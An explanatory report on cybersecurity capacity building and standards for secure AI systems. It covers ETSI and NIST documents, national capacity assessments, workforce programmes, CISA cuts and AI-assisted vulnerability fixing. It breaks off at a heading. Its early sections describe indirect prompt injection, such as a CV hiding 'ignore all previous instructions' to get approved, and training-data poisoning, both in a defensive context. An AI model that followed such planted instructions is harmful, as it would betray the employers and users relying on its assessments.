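# Cybersecurity capacity building and national standards for secure and reliable AI systems

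## What capacity building and AI standards are

Cybersecurity capacity building is lasting improvement in the people, institutions, money and tools that a country or organisation has for defending its computer systems. A standard is a document, agreed by a recognised body, that sets requirements or methods for common use. Governments use both to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems secure and reliable. To build capacity, they train and hire specialists, fund research and run shared services that find and repair flaws. To develop standards, they bring engineers, companies and officials together to agree on what a secure or reliable system has to do and how an outsider could check it.

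The first definition includes the word "lasting" because a ministry that buys scanning software but has nobody to run it next year gains little capacity. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2026, contains two typical capacity-building measures. President Trump gave the federal personnel office 60 days to expand the ways cybersecurity specialists can join the US Tech Force, a federal recruitment programme for technologists. He gave the budget office 30 days to determine whether existing grant programmes had money for applicants developing advanced AI tools to detect vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers exploit. Standards, rather than measures like these, address how an engineer should secure an AI system.

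### Security, reliability and robustness

AI security is the protection of an AI system, its data and its model against deliberate attack. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and digital technology, treats it as a branch of cybersecurity. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory government agency that publishes voluntary guidelines, applies the traditional test of computer security in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of a framework it is now revising. Under this test, a system is secure if its protections against unauthorised access and use preserve confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody alters the system without permission) and availability (the system works when people need it).

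Reliability needs no attacker. NIST borrows its definition from an international specification: a reliable item does what its users require, without failing, for a stated time and under stated conditions. The conditions carry most of the weight here. A speech recogniser with an excellent record in quiet offices has shown nothing about factory floors. Robustness, in the same specification, is a system's ability to keep up its performance when circumstances vary, and NIST extends this to uses that the designers never foresaw. The variation may be an accident, such as rain on a camera lens, or an attacker may have produced it on purpose, so robustness is the concern of security people and reliability people alike. (How to measure it is a separate and difficult question.)

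An AI system can be secure but unreliable, or the reverse. Suppose a hospital runs a model that flags tumours in scans. The model is on a closed network, the staff have checked where its training data came from, and no outsider has had access to it. Then the hospital buys a new scanner whose images have slightly different contrast, and the model begins to miss tumours. A security audit would find nothing wrong, because the system is still secure. NIST includes inaccurate but secure systems in its examples of undesirable ones.

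An example of the reverse case is a recruiting tool described in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, technical director for platforms research at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The tool scores each CV against the requirements of a job. It might do this well for every ordinary applicant, yet approve a candidate who hid a line of text in a CV telling it to ignore all previous instructions and approve the application. Specialists call it indirect prompt injection when an AI system follows instructions hidden in material it reads. Even extensive testing on honest CVs would not have exposed this weakness.

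### Why ordinary software security does not cover AI

Most conventional software security measures still apply to AI systems. An AI model is a file on a server, and the server needs passwords, updates and backups like any other. But these measures can't handle three properties of AI systems.

One way AI models differ from traditional software is that their behaviour comes from data. In an ordinary program, a person wrote the rules, so when something goes wrong an engineer can find the faulty lines, correct them and send out a patch. A model gets its behaviour from training, in which a procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers until the outputs fit the examples. No line of code shows how the model will treat an unusual case. An attacker who slips material into the training set can therefore change what the model does without altering the program code, and a review of that code won't reveal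 the change. This attack is called data poisoning, and ETSI cites it as one of the differences from traditional software that justify a separate standard. Repair is also harder, since it can mean tracing the bad data and training the model again.

The next property is how instructions reach the system. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) compares this with the old telephone network, which carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices. Anyone who could whistle the right tone could give commands to the switch. The remedy was a standard, Signaling System 7, which the telephone industry adopted in the 1980s. It moved the commands to a separate channel, so whistling no longer worked.

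Database software had a similar weakness and a similar fix. In an attack called SQL injection, someone types database commands into a web form and the database carries them out. Developers can stop this with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the text can never act as a command.

No such cure exists for large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots. An LLM predicts the next token, a word or a piece of one, from all the text so far. The developer's instructions and a stranger's email reach the model as one sequence of text, and nothing in the mechanism separates instructions from data. Developers can train a model to prioritise certain instructions or put labels around untrusted text, which makes attacks less likely to succeed. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection in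 the way that parameterised queries can eliminate SQL injection. He advises developers to assume that the model can be fooled and to limit what it can do. For example, a system that reads email from strangers should not have access to tools that a stranger should not use.

David C's view is a judgement about current LLMs, and it doesn't prove that every possible LLM would be vulnerable to prompt injection. But nobody today could meet a standard that required immunity to it. A standard can instead require limited privileges, logging and testing, though a system that complies in full can still carry some risk. If an organisation cannot accept that risk, he advises that an LLM may be the wrong tool for the job.

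An LLM can give different answers to the same question, because at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and most applications pick one by a weighted random draw. Software testers usually feed in a known input and compare the result with the expected one, but passing such a test once means little for an LLM. If an attack works once in 200 attempts, a tester who tries it once has a 99.5% chance of seeing it fail. To have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once, the tester needs about 600 attempts, assuming they are independent (0.995^598 ≈ 0.05). An attacker can keep trying, and can also reword the attack, since a filter that blocks one suspicious phrase leaves countless other ways to say the same thing. This is a large part of the case for placing safeguards outside the model, in ordinary code that gives the same result every time for the same input.

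### Kinds of document and what force they have

People use "standard" loosely for almost any official text about AI, but some of these texts are voluntary, while companies face fines for ignoring others.

A legislature passes a law, which is binding on its own, and regulators and courts enforce it. A US executive order is narrower because the president uses it mainly to direct federal agencies and cannot use it to write statutes.

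The other kinds are normally voluntary, at least to begin with. A formal standard is drafted by a committee of a recognised standards body and approved by the body's members. The same bodies issue technical specifications, which also contain requirements but go through a lighter approval process, so they appear sooner and carry less authority. Technical reports contain explanations and worked examples. A guideline is advice, usually from a government agency, and most of NIST's output on AI is of this kind. A code of practice sets out the conduct that a government expects of an industry, generally without a penalty for breaking it. A profile selects and ranks a general framework's outcomes for one use or technology, such as a hospital or a power grid, and has no more force than the framework itself.

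One text has passed through several of these forms in about two years. The British government consulted internationally in 2024 on a code of practice for the cyber security of AI. ETSI turned the material into a technical specification in April 2025, with an accompanying technical report that gives implementation examples. In December 2025 ETSI adopted a revised version as a European Standard, EN 304 223. The trade publication IoT Insider points out that this version has more authority than its predecessor because national standards organisations voted on it. Another specification explains how to assess a system against the requirements. The news service Wired-Gov reported that Britain would update its original code to match the European text.

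When the specification became a European Standard, national standards bodies had to publish or endorse the new text and withdraw any conflicting national standard. ETSI set 30 September 2026 as the deadline. The iTeh Standards catalogue gives 6 January 2026 as the publication date in Slovenia. These obligations apply only to the standards bodies, and companies can choose whether to follow the standard. For those that do, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. ETSI forbids its drafters to write "must" unless they are quoting.

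A voluntary standard gains force when a buyer writes it into a contract, a government requires its suppliers to follow it, or a legislature attaches a legal advantage to compliance. The European Union takes the last approach with harmonised standards, which standards bodies write at the European Commission's request and the Commission then cites in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities presume it has met the part of the law that the standard covers. China issues some national standards that are mandatory from the start.

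### Who does what

| Body | Where | Role |
|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | Worldwide | Write international standards; their members are national bodies |
| ETSI | Europe | Wrote the European baseline standard for AI security |
| CEN-CENELEC | Europe | Writes harmonised standards for the EU AI Act, the Union's 2024 law on AI |
| BSI and ANSI | UK and US | Represent their countries at ISO |
| European Commission | EU | Requests harmonised standards and cites them in the Official Journal |
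| NIST | US | Publishes voluntary guidelines and frameworks |
| CAISSI, formerly CAISI | US, within NIST | Tests AI models and works with industry on voluntary standards |
| CISA | US | Defends civilian federal systems and advises critical infrastructure |
| NCSC | UK | Advises government, business and the public on cyber security |
| TC260 | China | Drafts national cybersecurity standards |
| Cyber Security Agency | Singapore | Leads national cyber defence and issues guidelines |

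Some technical bodies also have political tasks. NIST describes the work of its AI testing centre in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The centre is to develop guidelines for measuring security and evaluate whether a model could help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. It is also to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and help ensure US dominance of international standards. Governments care who writes a standard partly because a country that writes one can favour the methods its own firms already use.

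The centre's name reflects Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The order directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence" (AI) in their letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, the new term has the same scope as the existing statutory definition of AI, and earlier laws, regulations and contracts keep their wording. The "SI" in *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, a NIST draft now open for comment, therefore means AI in the ordinary sense, not the hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities that "superintelligence" usually refers to.

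### Why standards and capacity need each other

ETSI addresses its standard "solely to professionals" with enough experience to understand and interpret it. This is standard legal wording, but applying the standard does require that experience. According to David C, even experienced web developers do not understand prompt injection well, and many security professionals wrongly assume it is similar to SQL injection. A developer with this poor understanding who is told to protect a system against malicious input will probably add a filter for suspicious phrases and record the requirement as met, leaving the system open to attack. ETSI seems to have anticipated this, since the first of the standard's 13 principles is to raise awareness of AI security threats.

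The history of SQL injection gives some idea of the harm that comes from leaving people untrained. Security researchers described the attack in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases and few were protected. According to David C, better defaults and habits made the attack rare only after a decade of break-ins and data leaks. He fears the same will happen as companies build LLMs into most of their applications, and this time developers have no complete fix available.

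Skilled people also need a shared standard, because without one their assessments may not be comparable. For example, two banks might assess the same chatbot. One bank's team looks for poisoned training data, the other's tries prompt injection, and both report that the product is secure. Each report may be competent, but the supplier cannot tell what the next customer will want, and a regulator cannot compare the two. A ministry that pays for training courses likewise has no agreed list of what graduates should be able to do. A shared document at least provides that list. David C aligned his advice on prompt injection with ETSI's specification, so developers who learn from his advice can find the matching requirement in the specification.

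## How countries measure and build cybersecurity capacity

Before a government pays for more cybersecurity specialists or better tools, it has to find out what it lacks. Two organisations are best known for helping with this. The Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC), a research centre at the University of Oxford, sends reviewers to the country. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, asks every member state to fill in a questionnaire and publishes the resulting scores.

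### How an Oxford review works

GCSCC's *Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model for Nations (CMM)* (2021) divides national capacity into five dimensions: policy and strategy, culture and society, knowledge and capabilities, law and regulation, and standards and technologies. The dimensions contain 23 factors, such as incident response, professional training and software quality. Most factors have several aspects. For training, these might be the supply of courses and the number of people who take them. Reviewers place each aspect at one of five stages.

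At the start-up stage, a country has at most discussed building cybersecurity capacity. At the formative stage, it has begun some activity, which may be new or disorganised. At the established stage, measures are in place and working, but the country has not thought hard about where spending would do the most good. At the strategic stage, it has made those choices based on its own circumstances. At the dynamic stage, it can change its strategy quickly when threats change, and other countries follow its lead.

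Each stage has a list of indicators, most of which a country either meets or doesn't, and the country must show evidence for all of them to reach that stage. For example, a government's public awareness campaign counts as established only if its content is explicitly linked to the national cybersecurity strategy. A factor gets the stage of its weakest aspect, as Creese, Dutton and colleagues explain in *Cybersecurity Capacity Building*. So if a country has excellent courses (strategic) that few people attend (formative), its training overall is formative. This stops a country from hiding a gap behind a success elsewhere, but a single missing document can keep a whole factor at a lower stage.

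A review starts with a local host, usually a ministry or regulator, inviting participants while the review team reads up on the country. They then hold what GCSCC describes as a three-day consultation. It has about ten sessions of about two hours, with 5 to 15 people in each. The host groups people by background, such as police and prosecutors, incident responders, intelligence officials, academics, companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Each group discusses one or two dimensions, and at least two groups cover each dimension so the reviewers can compare their accounts.

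The sessions are focus groups. GCSCC's *CMM Deployment Methodology* explains that researchers want participants to defend and criticise each other's views until they more or less agree on which indicators the country meets. An official who says the country has a crisis plan must be able to point to evidence of it. Afterwards the researchers sort their notes by indicator and look up facts the participants may not have known, such as whether the country has signed a convention on data protection.

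Analysis and drafting take about six weeks, according to the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise (GFCE), an international network that coordinates capacity aid. A board of experts reads the report before the country sees it. The government receives a grade for each aspect, recommendations and a list of priorities for investment. Many recommendations come directly from the model, because its indicators for the next stage show what the country lacks. The government can keep the report private, but Creese and colleagues found that only three nations wanted to.

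Governments also review the grades before they become final. Creese and colleagues report that each nation could review every judgement until both sides agreed, which often added up to a year. This is a sensible check on visitors who spent three days in the country, but it also gives officials with a reputation to protect a chance to argue for a better grade.

### The ITU's index

The ITU scores countries using documents rather than discussions. According to its *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024 Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), each country names an official to answer questions on law, technical measures, organisation, capacity development and cooperation. ITU staff check the documents and links submitted with each answer and award it 1, 0.5 or 0 points. An answer without evidence gets 0 unless the staff find some themselves. They then combine the points into a weighted average between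 0 and 100.

The weights are the average of recommendations from a group of experts. About 90% of those experts worked for governments, 2% for companies and 2% for civil society, so officials largely decided how much each government measure should count.

For the 2024 edition of its Global Cybersecurity Index, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) collected questionnaires from 152 countries and did desk research on the rest. Following recommendations from its member states, the ITU now sorts countries into five tiers instead of ranking them. It put 46 countries in the top tier, which requires at least 95 points out of 100, and 14 in the bottom tier. Nearly a quarter of the world's countries are therefore within five points of the maximum score, though most of them probably still have security work to do.

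The ITU warns against reading a high score on its Global Cybersecurity Index as a sign that a country is more secure or suffers fewer attacks. The index records whether a cybercrime law exists, but not whether the police enforce it. ITU's *Invitation to participate in the sixth edition of the Global Cybersecurity Index* (2026) schedules data collection for August to December 2026 and tentatively schedules the report for late 2027.

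Creese and colleagues compared the two assessments for 72 countries and found a correlation of 0.67, so differences on one measure account for less than half of the differences on the other (0.67 squared is about 0.45). The ITU's index is better for a quick look at almost every country, but a ministry choosing between funding a response team and funding a university course will learn more from an Oxford review.

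### Whether mature countries fare better

Creese and colleagues also tested whether maturity makes a difference. They gave each of 73 nations an average score between 1 (start-up) and 5 (dynamic), using Oxford reviews for 42 nations and a questionnaire that the Organization of American States ran in Latin America and the Caribbean for the other 31. The mean was 1.67, and 58 nations scored below 2 (formative).

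The researchers then used regression to estimate how outcomes vary with maturity, holding constant a country's wealth, its number of internet users and the share of its population online. The table gives the estimated difference associated with one additional stage of maturity.

| Outcome | Countries | Difference for one more stage |
|---|---|---|
| Unlicensed software, as a share of all installed software | 40 | 18 percentage points lower |
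| Computers that encountered malware | 41 | 5 percentage points lower, not statistically significant |
| Use of digital technology by individuals (scale of 1 to 7) | 58 | 0.61 higher |
| Use by businesses (same scale) | 58 | 0.60 higher |
| Use by government (same scale) | 58 | 0.69 higher |
| Citizens' voice and government accountability (about −2.5 to 2.5) | 73 | 0.56 higher |

Creese and colleagues conclude that capacity building matters, but most of these outcomes have little to do with security. People in a well-run country may buy their software and use online services for many reasons. Malware is the outcome closest to the purpose of capacity building, but it has the weakest evidence. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 15 points lower to 5 points higher, so the data are consistent with a large benefit, no benefit or slight harm. Creese and colleagues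 plausibly attribute this to the small number of countries with malware data. The malware figures also come only from computers running Microsoft's security products and, as they note, don't cover users of pirated software.

*Cyber Security Capacity*, an earlier study by Dutton, Creese and colleagues, covered about 120 countries but had to infer capacity from indirect indicators. It found fewer malware problems in countries with more capacity. Creese and colleagues write that their better data validate the earlier result, but the data do not validate the finding about malware.

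National wealth and the number of internet users together explain 68% of the variation in cybersecurity maturity. The coefficient that Creese and colleagues report implies that doubling income per head is associated with an increase of about 0.15 of a maturity stage. Their text gives a far larger effect because it treats a coefficient on the logarithm of income as the effect of a 1% rise. *The social and cultural shaping of cybersecurity capacity building* (Creese, Dutton and Esteve-González, 2021) likewise found that national development and the scale of internet use best explain a society's security culture, though some countries did better or worse than these factors would predict.

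The World Bank's *From Fiction to Reality* reports that cyber incidents rose by a factor of 3.1 between 2014 and 2023 in countries with weak cybersecurity, and by a factor of 2 in those with stronger cybersecurity. A World Bank researcher told the interview site Active Cyber (2025) that the study used the ITU's index to classify countries as weak or strong. These multiples depend heavily on the starting point. A country that went from 10 known incidents to 31 would have a larger multiple than one that went from 100 to 200, although the second added far more incidents. Countries also differ in how many of their incidents become known.

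Vergara Cobos, Cakir and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Cybersecurity in Economic Performance*, tried to estimate the causal effect of cybersecurity on industries and whole economies. They combined data on governments' commitments with more than 10,000 disclosed incidents in 190 countries and 21 industries. Because rich countries can afford more security, they used an instrumental variable, which is something that shifts the suspected cause but can affect the outcome only through it. The method relies on this assumption, which the data can't prove. The World Bank estimates that a developing country could raise its GDP per head by around 1.5% if it improved its protection and cut its major incidents from about 50 to 7.

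A correlation between cybersecurity capacity and good outcomes across countries has several possible explanations. Honest and competent governments may produce both. Incidents can also lead countries to build capacity, as when a country hires incident responders because attackers have crippled its tax office. In data from a single point in time, that country would have high capacity and many incidents, which would make capacity seem useless or even harmful. Only 11 of the 73 nations in the Oxford study had high incomes, so the results are weak evidence about countries like the United States or Germany.

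A stronger test would follow countries over time and compare those that invested with similar ones that didn't. Some of the material exists; for example, GCSCC's *CMM Reviews Around the World* lists reviews of Uganda in 2015 and 2020. For now, the case for spending on capacity depends less on these regressions than on the practical need for people to install patches.

### Measuring readiness for AI

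GCSCC's *The CMM*, the centre's introduction to its model, still offers the 2021 edition, which predates ChatGPT, so a country could reach the model's dynamic stage even if nobody there knew how to test a chatbot for prompt injection. In March 2026 the centre published a separate tool, *The National AI Cybersecurity Readiness Metric*, after two years of work, consultations with more than 200 experts and trials in three countries. It has 59 indicators in ten areas, including law enforcement and defence.

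Its education indicators measure whether universities and professional trainers cover AI-related security risks, and whether enough people take the courses to meet employers' demand. Others assess whether regulators have the skills to oversee AI security and whether organisations look for "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that employees use without permission. Unlike the older model, the metric doesn't sort its indicators into stages. Some are very easy to satisfy, including several that require only that "consideration has been given" to something.

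The metric divides AI-related cybersecurity risks into those from attackers who use AI and those from weaknesses in AI systems. It puts disinformation, deepfakes and similar problems in a separate category of broader risks. Training people to resist attackers who use AI does not prepare them to protect an AI system. For example, learning to recognise a phishing email written by a chatbot does not teach an employee how to find poisoned examples in a training set.

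Mongolia was the first country to try the metric. The country's first ordinary review took place in October 2024. According to GCSCC's *Reviewing the Impacts of National AI Readiness Assessments*, the Oxford team returned in February 2025 to present the findings to more than 200 people and used the same visit for the AI trial. The Japanese aid agency and the British Foreign Office took part in the trial. GCSCC's *First Trial of AI Cybersecurity Readiness Metric Completed in Mongolia* reports that the timing gave the government an opportunity to build security into its new national AI strategy.

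### Training and hiring

The NICE Workforce Framework, published by NIST, gives the United States a shared list of the tasks, knowledge and skills involved in cybersecurity jobs. Colleges can use it to design courses, and agencies can write job advertisements in the same terms. In 2024 NIST added AI security to the framework's competency areas, which are clusters of related knowledge and skills. This area covers protecting AI systems from attack. The framework only lists skills, and teaching them still requires funding for courses.

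The National Science Foundation's CyberCorps scholarship pays students' tuition and a stipend. In return, they must work for government for as long as the scholarship lasted, or it turns into a loan. This works only while agencies are hiring. President Trump froze most federal civilian hiring for much of 2025, so few agencies could offer graduates the government jobs they needed. Universities design the courses, so whether students learn to secure AI systems depends largely on where they study.

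The US Tech Force is a quicker route because it recruits people who already have technical skills. The federal personnel office launched it in December 2025 and aimed for a first group of about 1,000 technologists on terms of up to two years. Section 2(f) of the June 2026 White House order widens this route for cybersecurity specialists, but it does not set a number of recruits or require any knowledge of securing AI. The order also adds no money, so agencies must carry it out with whatever Congress has appropriated.

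Britain's CyberFirst programme, which the NCSC began in 2016, has offered courses for schoolchildren and bursaries for students. In June 2025 the government announced TechFirst, a wider £187 million scheme for digital and AI skills that builds on CyberFirst. Such a scheme can train many people to use or build AI, and some of them may go on to specialise in AI security, but its budget doesn't show how many will.

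The European Commission set up the Cybersecurity Skills Academy in April 2023, when it estimated that the EU was short of between 260,000 and 500,000 cybersecurity professionals. The academy brings together courses, certificates and funding from many providers in one place for people who want to enter the profession or change jobs. It uses a skills framework that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published in 2022. The framework describes 12 typical jobs, including penetration tester, auditor and incident responder. None of the 12 is a specialist in AI security, and course providers decide whether to teach penetration testers how to attack chatbots.

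### Money for local governments

Small towns rarely have a security specialist, even though they may run a water plant. In its 2021 infrastructure law, the US Congress provided $1 billion over four years for the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program. Each state must write a security plan and pass at least 80% of its grant on to local governments. The money can pay for monitoring tools, staff training and better backups. Congress decided what the plans must cover before most towns had AI systems to protect, and the requirements do not include AI security.

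The programme's yearly funding peaked at about $375 million in 2023 and fell to about $92 million in 2025. Its original authority expired in September 2025, and Congress at first extended it only until the end of January 2026. With funding this uncertain, a county can buy a one-year software licence but would struggle to offer anyone a long-term job.

Local governments have also lost a free shared service. The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, run by a non-profit organisation, used to warn them of threats and help with incidents free of charge, mostly with federal money. CISA ended its funding for the center on 30 September 2025 and said it would support states and localities through grants, free tools and its own regional advisers. The center turned to membership fees, which the places that most needed the free service are likely to find hardest to afford.

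### Aid abroad

Poorer countries often depend on outside money both to assess their cybersecurity capacity and to build it. The GFCE, which governments, companies and international organisations founded in The Hague in 2015, mainly puts countries that need help in touch with those that can provide it. Its *Assessing and developing cybersecurity capability* recommends the Oxford model as a way to set priorities. The World Bank set up a cybersecurity trust fund in 2021 with money from donor governments. The ITU helps countries draft strategies, set up national incident response teams and practise in exercises called CyberDrills.

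The ITU both grades countries on cybersecurity and offers to help them improve their grades. This makes sense because the gaps in a country's score show where help could go, but it also tempts countries to work on whatever earns points on the questionnaire. The ITU tells countries to look beyond their scores and make sure their work has an effect.

Myanmar shows how fragile the results of capacity building can be. Oxford and the World Bank reviewed the country's cybersecurity capacity with a government ministry, finishing in December 2018. *CMM Review Myanmar 2018*, an entry in the Cybil Portal's database of capacity projects, says the aim was to help the country develop an investment strategy. In February 2021 the army seized power and took control of any capacity the government had built by then, and donors had no way to take it back.

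These programmes mostly deal with general security, which AI systems also need. Of the international efforts described here, only the new Oxford metric specifically covers the security of AI systems, and it is used to assess countries but provides no training.

### Staff and budget cuts at CISA

The US government was losing many of its specialists while it looked for new ways to recruit them. In April 2025, Temple-Raston and Smalley (2025), in *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA*, reported a plan to remove some 1,300 people from CISA. A source told them that the agency would cut about half of its full-time staff and 40% of its contractors.

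The actual losses were smaller but still severe. Greig (2026) reported in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* that by August 2026 nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of the workforce, had left CISA or been dismissed since President Trump took office. Acting director Nick Andersen planned to hire about 300 people to fill some of the vacancies. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* that about 250 prospective recruits were waiting for security clearance in September. Andersen was giving priority to operational teams and regional staff.

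The president's budget proposal for 2027 would cut another $700 million from the agency, which could mean 900 more layoffs, according to *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* (Clark and Mannix, 2026). The cut would need Congress's approval. If the 1,000 people who left were almost a third of the agency, somewhat more than 2,000 remain. The 250 recruits would replace a quarter of the people who left, but 900 layoffs would then cut the remaining staff by around two-fifths.

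The administration's stated reason for the cuts is that CISA had strayed from its job. Its 2026 budget request accused the agency of censoring Americans, a reference to CISA's work on election misinformation, and said the cuts would return it to defending federal networks and critical infrastructure. Temple-Raston and Smalley describe a White House still angry about what it saw as CISA's part in suppressing conservative views. That objection could justify ending the misinformation work, but it does not explain why the agency should have fewer people to help a hospital or a power company. The same administration also gave CISA more duties in its June 2026 order, including widening local authorities' access to security tools.

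Nobody has yet measured the damage from the cuts. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner asked CISA whether they had weakened its support for states (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Sen. Warner probes whether cyber agency workforce cuts weakened state support*). In August Democratic members of the House asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate. They wrote that little was known about how CISA had replaced the knowledge it lost. Greig gives the example of David Stern, who had been the driving force behind the agency's ransomware warning programme before he left. A new recruit can fill his post once they have security clearance, but will need time to build the same contacts and experience.

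## Government services that find and fix software flaws with AI

A government that is short of specialists can try to save them work by looking for software flaws centrally. If a hundred water companies use the same program, a shared service could find a flaw in it once and help all of them fix it. The US government opened such a service, called Gold Eagle, in July 2026. It uses AI to cope with the many flaws that others are finding with AI. How much a service like this can achieve depends on which steps in fixing a flaw are slow.

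### How a flaw gets fixed

Suppose a researcher testing a free software library that opens image files finds that a file with a false size in its header makes the library write to memory it should not touch. She may have found this flaw by fuzzing, which means feeding a program millions of malformed inputs until one makes it crash. An AI model can also find flaws by reading the code for mistakes, much as a human reviewer would.

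Because many crashes are harmless, the researcher next validates the crash by reproducing it and working out whether an attacker could use it to take over a computer. According to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive (2026), some of the reports that developers receive are completely inaccurate.

She then reports the flaw privately to the maintainer (the company or volunteer who looks after the code) so that attackers don't hear of it before a fix exists. She usually sets a date for publishing the flaw, since otherwise the maintainer could ignore her for years. If she can't reach the maintainer, or if the flaw affects many products, she can turn to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a federally funded team at Carnegie Mellon University that mediates between researchers and software makers. CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after the first report.

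The maintainer has to rank the flaw against everything else that needs fixing. The flaw usually also gets a number in the CVE catalogue, a public list that lets everyone refer to it by the same name. The maintainer then writes a patch, checks that it doesn't break anything and releases a new version. Companies that built the library into their own products have to release new versions too.

Finally, every hospital, bank and town hall that uses one of those products has to install the update. A hospital may need to take a scanner out of service for an evening, and some industrial equipment can't be updated at all. Delay is dangerous because, once the update is released, attackers can compare the old code with the new and work out which flaw it fixes.

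AI speeds up discovery, validation and patch writing, but it also speeds up attackers. Cybersecurity Dive reported in August 2026 that attackers can now use AI to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack within minutes. Google's security firm Mandiant had found in March that patches came, on average, seven days after the attacks they were meant to stop. AI is much less help to a volunteer who must decide whether to trust a stranger's patch, or to a hospital that must find a time to take a scanner offline to patch it.

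### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

In August 2023 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest to test how much of this work machines could do alone. Teams built systems to find and patch flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The systems had to work without human help during scored rounds. The organisers planted flaws in real programs, so they knew what there was to find. A system earned points for an input that triggered a flaw, and more points for a patch that removed the flaw without breaking the program. Slow submissions earned less, and inaccurate ones reduced a team's score.

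DARPA announced the results of the seven-team final in August 2025. Together, the teams' systems analysed 54 million lines of code, found 54 planted flaws (roughly four-fifths of the total) and patched 43. In the semi-final a year earlier, the systems had found 22 and patched 15. Each task in the final cost about $152 on average. Team Atlanta, a group of researchers from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two South Korean universities, scored 393 points and won $4 million. The security companies Trail of Bits and Theori came second and third, with 219 and 211 points.

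The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11 of them. This is probably the more important result, since planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. The totals combine the work of all seven teams, so an organisation using only one of the systems should expect to find fewer flaws. A maintainer might also reject a patch that passes a contest's tests, for example because it disables a feature that the tests don't cover. But AI models have improved greatly since August 2025, so the scores are now a low estimate of what such systems can do. DARPA had the finalists release their systems as open source.

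### More reports than repairs

The French technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, more than twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. GitHub, where developers store and share code, is one of more than 530 organisations that can issue CVE numbers. By August 2026, it had published over 7,000 of them that year, which a GitHub employee quoted by Cybersecurity Dive believed was an annual record for any of these organisations.

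Attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, a share that Clubic reported had stayed about the same. If the share is constant while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws also doubles, to roughly 1,400 so far in 2026. The figure leaves out attacks that nobody has noticed. Good ranking of flaws is valuable because a defender who knew in advance which 1,400 attackers would use could safely leave most of the other 98,600 for later.

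Repairs lag far behind the discovery of software flaws by AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, a repair rate of about 4%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The true rate may be higher, because some reports are recent and some maintainers may have fixed flaws before the ledger was updated. But even if it were five times as high, nearly four in five of the flaws would still be open. A public service that only found more flaws would add to the backlog.

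### What President Trump ordered in June 2026

Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a "scramble" to use the newest AI models to find and patch flaws before criminals exploit them. As part of the government's response, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 2 gave agencies 30 days, until 2 July, to do the following.

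| Task | Responsible | Public result |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritise the defence of national security systems, such as intelligence networks | Committee on National Security Systems | No clear public record |
| Prioritise the defence of the military's own systems | Department of War | No clear public record |
| Speed up the defence of civilian federal systems | CISA | Binding directive, 10 June |
| Establish or expand services that support AI-enabled defensive tools | CISA | Share in running Gold Eagle |
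| Make security tools easier to get for states, towns and small operators | CISA | No clear public record of a new programme |
| Form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse | Treasury | Gold Eagle, announced 14 July |
| Look for grant money for AI that detects flaws | Budget office | No clear public record |

Outsiders can't easily check the first two tasks because the president's request for "appropriate and expeditious action" was vague and much of the work on these systems is secret.

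CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 for civilian systems on 10 June, eight days after the order, so its staff had probably been drafting it for some time. According to CISA (2026), the directive updates and combines two older ones and requires federal agencies to rank flaws by four criteria: whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether an attack can run automatically, and how much damage a successful attacker could do.

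If a flaw meets all four criteria, the agency has three days to fix it and must check whether someone has already broken in, as CyberScoop reported. Agencies can put off fixing lower-risk flaws. They had 60 days to update their processes and have 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to start meeting the new deadlines, so nobody yet knows how well they will meet them.

The directive applies only to federal agencies, though CISA recommends its methods to everyone. It therefore does little for the rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities that the president named in the order. He told CISA to make security tools easier for these organizations to get, including, "where appropriate", frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models). A small hospital with such a model would still need someone to rank the flaws the model found and install the fixes.

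### How Gold Eagle works

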